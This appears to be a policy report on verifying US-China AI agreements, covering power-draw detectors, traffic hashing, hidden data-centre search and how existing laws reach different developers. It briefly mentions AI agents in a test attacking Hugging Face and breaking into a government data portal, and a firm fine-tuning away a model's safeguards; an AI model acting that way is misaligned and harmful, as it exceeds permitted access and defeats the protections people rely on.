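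Inspectors could also measure the electricity that chips use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software that had learned only from examples of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. Kimpson cites two other 2026 studies in which software recognised training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but that software had to learn from examples of training.

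These results are impressive, but the test was small. The chip ran a model with 168 million weights, and nobody tried to adapt to the detector. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, too few to estimate a rate. If 29,000 chips each produced false alarms that often, inspectors would get about 79,000 a day. A large training run involves thousands of chips, so inspectors could ignore most of these alarms by looking for many chips that raise the alarm together.

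A third method records the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hashes everything that passes. Inspectors receive only the hashes. They can later pick some at random and require the developer to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work. If the developer has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

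The developer can watch the line that carries hashes to the inspectors and confirm that nothing else leaves on it. The device is meant to make it infeasible to get the results of secret training out through the cables. It would not directly prevent the training itself, and guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification but haven't built the device. They think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months.

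### Hidden sites

None of these methods helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the chance of finding a data centre falls as its size decreases. The last column of the table adds how much computing the chips could do in 100 days at the speed assumed earlier.

| Size in H100s | Electricity | What an observer might see | FLOP in 100 days |
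|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container | 3.5 × 10²³ |

Satellites can find most of the largest sites if nobody has tried to hide them. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis, and say that intelligence agencies may do better. They don't think anyone can rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is hiding them.

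Electricity records become less useful as sites get smaller. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories have one too. A load of 0.1 megawatts looks like that of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Getting the records also requires help from the local power company, which a cheating government can forbid.

Chip accounting involves counting the chips that factories have made and looking for any that are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. The largest hidden cluster could contain at most that many chips, which is more than 30 times the number needed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

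People may be a better source of evidence than pictures, because a hidden project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, and any of them might talk. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 300 staff would have a 95% chance of being exposed that year, and one with 10 staff about 10%. The real chance depends on how loyal or frightened people are, which is why Baker and colleagues want programmes that reward whistleblowers and protect them from their own governments. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts.

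Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without anyone's permission, but they may be unwilling to show other countries their evidence. Inspectors who visit a suspected site can show everyone what they find. They need the host's consent to visit, so an agreement can make refusal a violation in itself. Nuclear inspectors already treat refusal as a sign of guilt.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. They also find that existing proposals focus more on known sites. This imbalance is worrying because a cheat would exploit whichever check is weaker, although they add that research on hidden sites may progress more slowly.

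### What is ready

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each complete layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a government trying to cheat would have to defeat all six. If three layers each missed half of all violations independently, together they would miss one in eight. The real share missed would be higher, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

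In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the names, inspections and interviews would belong to the first, hashes and repeated training to the second, and special wiring or sensors to the third. They also examine how to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. For example, "this company trains responsibly" would have to become something like "this site did no training run above 10²⁴ FLOP". They conclude that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research, testing and work with governments and industry.

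| Method | What it can show | What the inspector learns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating parts of declared training | Whether the record matches the work | Hashes and the checker's verdict | Pilot system being built |
| Hashing all traffic | Whether data going in and out matches the records | Hashes and their timing | Proposed; parts in a pilot |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily train together | The wiring | Proposed; uses mostly existing parts |
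| Measuring current | Whether a chip's work resembles what its owner declared | The pattern of electricity use | Laboratory prototype |
| Security features in chips | Which code ran | Logs, ideally without the secrets | Basic versions exist; not proven against states |
| Visiting declared sites | How many chips are there, and signs of tampering | The site and its equipment | Exists |
| Satellite images | Large sites nobody declared | The outside of buildings | Exists |
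| Chip accounting | How many chips are missing | Sales and ownership | Partly exists |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Possibly trade secrets too | Exists in other fields |

Existing methods mostly show where chips are, and most of those still in development are meant to show what the chips are used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says most of the methods it describes need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, gives a slightly more hopeful assessment: some agreements could rely on existing hardware, and governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

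If training methods become ten times more efficient each year, training that needs 29,000 chips today would need only 29 after three years. Inspectors could still watch the newest and largest projects, which Shavit thinks may matter most.

### What would still get past the inspectors

Developers are getting better at training across several sites, which makes each site harder to notice. Governments can respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but this means more inspections of ordinary businesses. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to keep governments from intruding on everyone else, so smaller projects would go unchecked.

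Inference is even harder to police because a dangerous model may run on only eight chips. If the model's weights have never leaked, the most promising answer is to keep them inside a heavily guarded data centre and monitor every use there.

Altered hardware especially threatens the technical methods. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections, and relies on physical inspections to find the tampering. A government may also distrust chips that its rival designed. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single test that could rule out tampering by a very capable opponent during design or manufacture. They therefore avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust.

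As a last resort, Barnett notes, states could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This is far easier to check than what a running chip is doing, and it reveals no secrets. But states would lose everything useful the chips were doing, so a government would agree only if it was very frightened.

### The nuclear test bans

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban all tests but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow each year. According to the magazine War on the Rocks, the treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive verification. For AI, governments might similarly limit large new data centres, which satellites can see, but not what happens inside them.

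A second treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States put off ratifying it for years, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured an explosion at each other's test sites. Two years later the governments agreed on detailed rules for inspections, and the treaty came into force.

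The comparison with nuclear testing is encouraging about demonstrations, but it makes checking AI training look easier than it is. Instruments can detect a large underground explosion from another continent, but they could not distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work at that distance. A data centre may also serve hospitals, banks and an army from the same building, whereas test sites had no customers. A limit in FLOP has to fall as methods improve, while a kiloton means the same today as it did in 1974. If inspectors miss one training run, people can keep copying the resulting model.

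AI inspectors would therefore need more access than test-ban inspectors had, and to sites more valuable to their owners. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump as saying in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in mid-November the system the US and China had planned for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working.

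### A test that could persuade sceptics

Sceptics doubt that the checks would catch a determined state, and companies fear that they would leak trade secrets. One experiment could address both concerns. A company would run about 1,000 chips on its normal work for several months under full monitoring. One team with a state's resources would try to train a forbidden model on those chips without the inspectors knowing when. A second team would receive everything the inspectors received and try to work out the company's secrets from it. If the inspectors caught all 29 of 29 independent attempts, we could be 95% confident that they catch at least nine in ten such attempts. They would also have to report every false alarm, because a company won't tolerate a system that keeps stopping legitimate work.

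Parts of this experiment have begun. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that records traffic and repeats computations on a rack of H200s. It also says that another firm, Lucid Computing, has equipped racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and that the team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. This is the builders' own account, but publishing failures makes it easier to believe. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends starting with a site that does only inference, where the claim is simplest to check.

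Hidden sites need a different test. A government could conceal clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips on its own territory and ask an ally's analysts to find them. The present estimate rests on a single analysis, and this test would replace that analysis with results for hidden sites of several sizes.

The trial would be most persuasive if the United States and China each checked one of the other's computing clusters, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear explosions. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the two countries use their AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. They could begin with older chips and a published model, so that neither side risked revealing secrets. If attackers could still regularly defeat the checks, governments would know not to base a treaty on these methods, but they could still rely on counting chips and switching them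 off.

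## Which developers present laws and agreements reach

By December 2026 the European Union, China and several American states had binding rules for advanced AI, but the United States had no comprehensive federal law. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia argues that the states stepped in because Congress did not act (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

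The European rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that are about as capable as the most advanced ones and could do serious harm across the EU if they failed. The American state laws centre on a safety framework, a document in which a company explains how it measures and manages catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Whom it binds, and when | What it requires | Who is outside it |
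|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties (since August 2025) | Anyone who puts a model on the EU market, if training took over 10²⁵ FLOP or the European Commission judges the model equally capable | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Military and national-security uses; research on models not yet on the market |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Private developers that train with over 10²⁶ FLOP; the framework duty also requires yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Governments; smaller training runs; firms with less revenue, for the framework |
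| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same developers as in California | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| China's generative-AI measures (since August 2023) | Anyone offering such a service to the public in mainland China | Follow content rules; for services that could sway public opinion, pass a security assessment and register algorithms | Research, and products not offered to the Chinese public |
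| US executive order (June 2026) | Developers of "covered frontier models" that volunteer | Government review before release | Anyone who declines |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, with no legal penalty | Everyone else |

Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test of $500 million.

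The executive order partly reversed Trump's own policy, as he had revoked President Biden's compulsory rules for developers 17 months earlier (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the new order (Fortune, 2026), which is less surprising given that they can refuse the review.

None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before training a model.

### A leading American company

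A leading American company falls under more of these rules than any other developer. It has to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and can be punished for breaking it. But the company writes the framework, so it decides how much risk is acceptable. California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

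The EU has stronger powers. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make companies restrict or withdraw a model. That second power comes closer to stopping a dangerous system than anything else in these laws. But it mainly affects models on the European market, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model that was mainly behind the attack on Hugging Face.

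California's law covers models that a company uses only internally. A company's framework must address the risks of internal use, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. The rule for reporting incidents is narrower. A developer that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so the law may not have required OpenAI to report it.

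New York nearly went further. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

A leading American company's own managers are the people most likely to stop it from building a dangerous system. Disclosure may make them more careful, since staff, investors and courts can compare what the company does with what it has published.

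### A Chinese developer that publishes its models

China's measures require a company to have its chatbot assessed before offering it to the Chinese public, but the assessment mostly covers forbidden content. The measures don't apply to a company that only publishes weights for people abroad. Chinese officials have plenty of informal power over companies, though, and could probably stop a release that worried them.

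European law can cover developers who only offer a model for free download, because the Commission treats that as placing it on the market. The AI Act's exemptions for open models don't apply to those with systemic risk. However, DeepSeek-V3's training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 30% of the European threshold for systemic risk and 3% of the Californian threshold. A bigger successor could cross the European threshold, and the Commission could then fine its developer. Collecting the fine from a company with no property in Europe would be difficult, and people would already have copied the model's files.

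At present a shortage of chips probably restrains such a developer more than any safety law does.

### A small firm that alters a released model

Suppose a small firm downloads the illustrative model from the first section, which has 400 billion weights and took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The firm trains it further on 10 million word-pieces to remove its safeguards. This takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

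or about 17 hours of work for one chip at the speed assumed earlier. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who alters a model takes on its developer's duties if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here a third would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 500,000 times what the firm used. The firm is also far below the American revenue tests.

The one-third rule makes sense for the thousands of businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes, but it measures effort, and removing safeguards takes very little effort. No AI law in the table would stop this firm before it caused harm. Ordinary criminal law forbids hacking and making biological weapons, and may deter the firm or punish it later. The last good chance to prevent the harm is before the original developer publishes the weights.

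### A secret state project

The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. California's law doesn't count governments as developers, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. China's measures apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a secret project. A government can impose rules on its own project, but outsiders couldn't check that it follows them.

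A lack of chips, sabotage by a rival, or the caution of the people in charge might stop a secret project, but none of these depends on the laws in the table.

### What Congress may add

The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes it as covering only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws stay in force.

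The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This would be significant because it would cover work inside a company well before any release. The bill's Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes by the end of November.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with 56 of the Senate's 100 seats by Lau and colleagues' count. Most bills need 60 votes there, and Trump can veto them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for mandatory rules on the most advanced models, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

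Industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told Keith's panel that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections. A strict national standard would meet both aims. The disagreement is about what happens if the standard is weak, or starts strict but becomes outdated.

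The administration has meanwhile attacked state laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one before any court ruled. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore weaken a state law even if the administration cannot override it.

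Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would mostly add duties for the leading American company. It would still not cover a Chinese developer that trains models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a small firm that alters a model, or a foreign state's project.

### The talks between the United States and China

Only agreements between states could cover most of those gaps. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to start a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Korea Times, 2026) quotes these terms from the White House's account, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's account was similar, but *US-China AI hotline?* (Mint) reports that Beijing would say only that it "respects" the American wording.

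These agreements do not limit what either country may build, and they include no verification. War on the Rocks (2026) classifies them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to avoid misunderstandings.

Such a channel could still prevent a disaster. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents had already got into an Australian government data portal. An investor quoted in the same report says the channel's value depends on whether the text defines an "incident" and on who answers at each end.

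*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected more from the next US-China summit and planned for the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. There Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he also said "we have to be careful". Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese government's account.

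The day after the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not describe them or give a date. Bessent said the same day that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

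The military understanding limits how armies use AI, not which systems anyone builds. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work. Nobody outside an army could easily tell whether a human made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice in two seconds.

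Trump's two positions may be consistent, since he could oppose rules made by an international body and still accept a bargain with Xi. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so that bargain could cover many of them. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

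Modest agreements sometimes grow. War on the Rocks notes that the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 led to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987, and that President Obama used the hotline in 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in an election. Such agreements can also end quickly. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under another one.

### Compute, revenue or capability

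Whoever writes the next rule has to choose what triggers it. Compute is one option, since developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and inspectors may be able to check the figure. But, as Barnett pointed out, a limit in FLOP has to fall as methods improve. If they improve tenfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in two years, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. Lowering the threshold at the same rate would eventually cover universities and small businesses.

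A revenue test exempts small companies that couldn't afford a compliance department, and it covers companies with many customers, whose mistakes would affect more people. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a leading model without selling anything. State projects and people who steal a model have no revenue either.

California requires a framework only when a developer passes both tests. If passing one were enough, the law would cover the start-up, but also any large retailer that trained a small model to predict sales.

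People care about what a model can do, so a rule could apply to any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, whatever the model's size or owner. But nobody knows a model's abilities until after training, and measuring them takes expensive tests. A developer that wants to avoid regulation also has a reason to test badly.

Europe combines these approaches. It presumes that a model trained with a large amount of compute is dangerous enough to regulate, but the developer may argue against this, and the Commission can add smaller models that turn out to be unusually capable. This seems better than any single test, because officials can use compute to decide where to look first and capability to correct mistakes. They still need to hear about a small but dangerous model in time.

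### Rules on release and rules on training

A model's release is easy to regulate because it happens in public. For open-weight models, it is also the last point at which a rule can do much good. A release rule still lets researchers build and study unreleased systems, which careful developers need to do.

A system can cause harm before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and a thief can take a model that its owner never intended to publish. Rules on training would cover these dangers but would require much more intrusive supervision. As a middle course, a government could start by regulating how companies train, test and guard their largest models without deciding which ones they may build. For example, it could require companies to monitor agents and meet minimum standards of security against theft. Neither requirement would stop a company that sincerely believed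 its dangerous system was safe.

### Whether to bind domestic companies first

A government can wait for an international agreement before restricting its own companies, or restrict them and hope that others follow.

The case for regulating before other governments do is partly practical. Any treaty would need domestic laws to bind companies, and a country that already has inspectors and tested procedures can make a more believable offer. China is unlikely to accept limits that Washington doesn't impose on American firms. Governments can also imitate each other's rules, as New York did with California's law. Fiefia has proposed a similar bill in Utah and plans to reintroduce it.

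Trump's administration argues the opposite. Bessent says an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks. On this view, restricting American companies weakens the country and gives China a concession that America might have traded for something in a negotiation. Companies might also move their work elsewhere, though Trump has said he would penalise those that build data centres abroad.

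A poor first law can also hinder a better one. Fiefia criticised a federal proposal to override state laws for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

How much a country loses by regulating first depends on the rule. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents take very little time away from research, so the fear of losing a lead is a weak objection to the laws in the table. It is a much stronger objection to a long halt in training. A government could pass a law requiring such a halt that takes effect only when named rivals accept the same limit. Other governments could then see exactly what it was offering, and its own companies would lose nothing while they waited. But the law would not make those companies safer until the rivals agreed.
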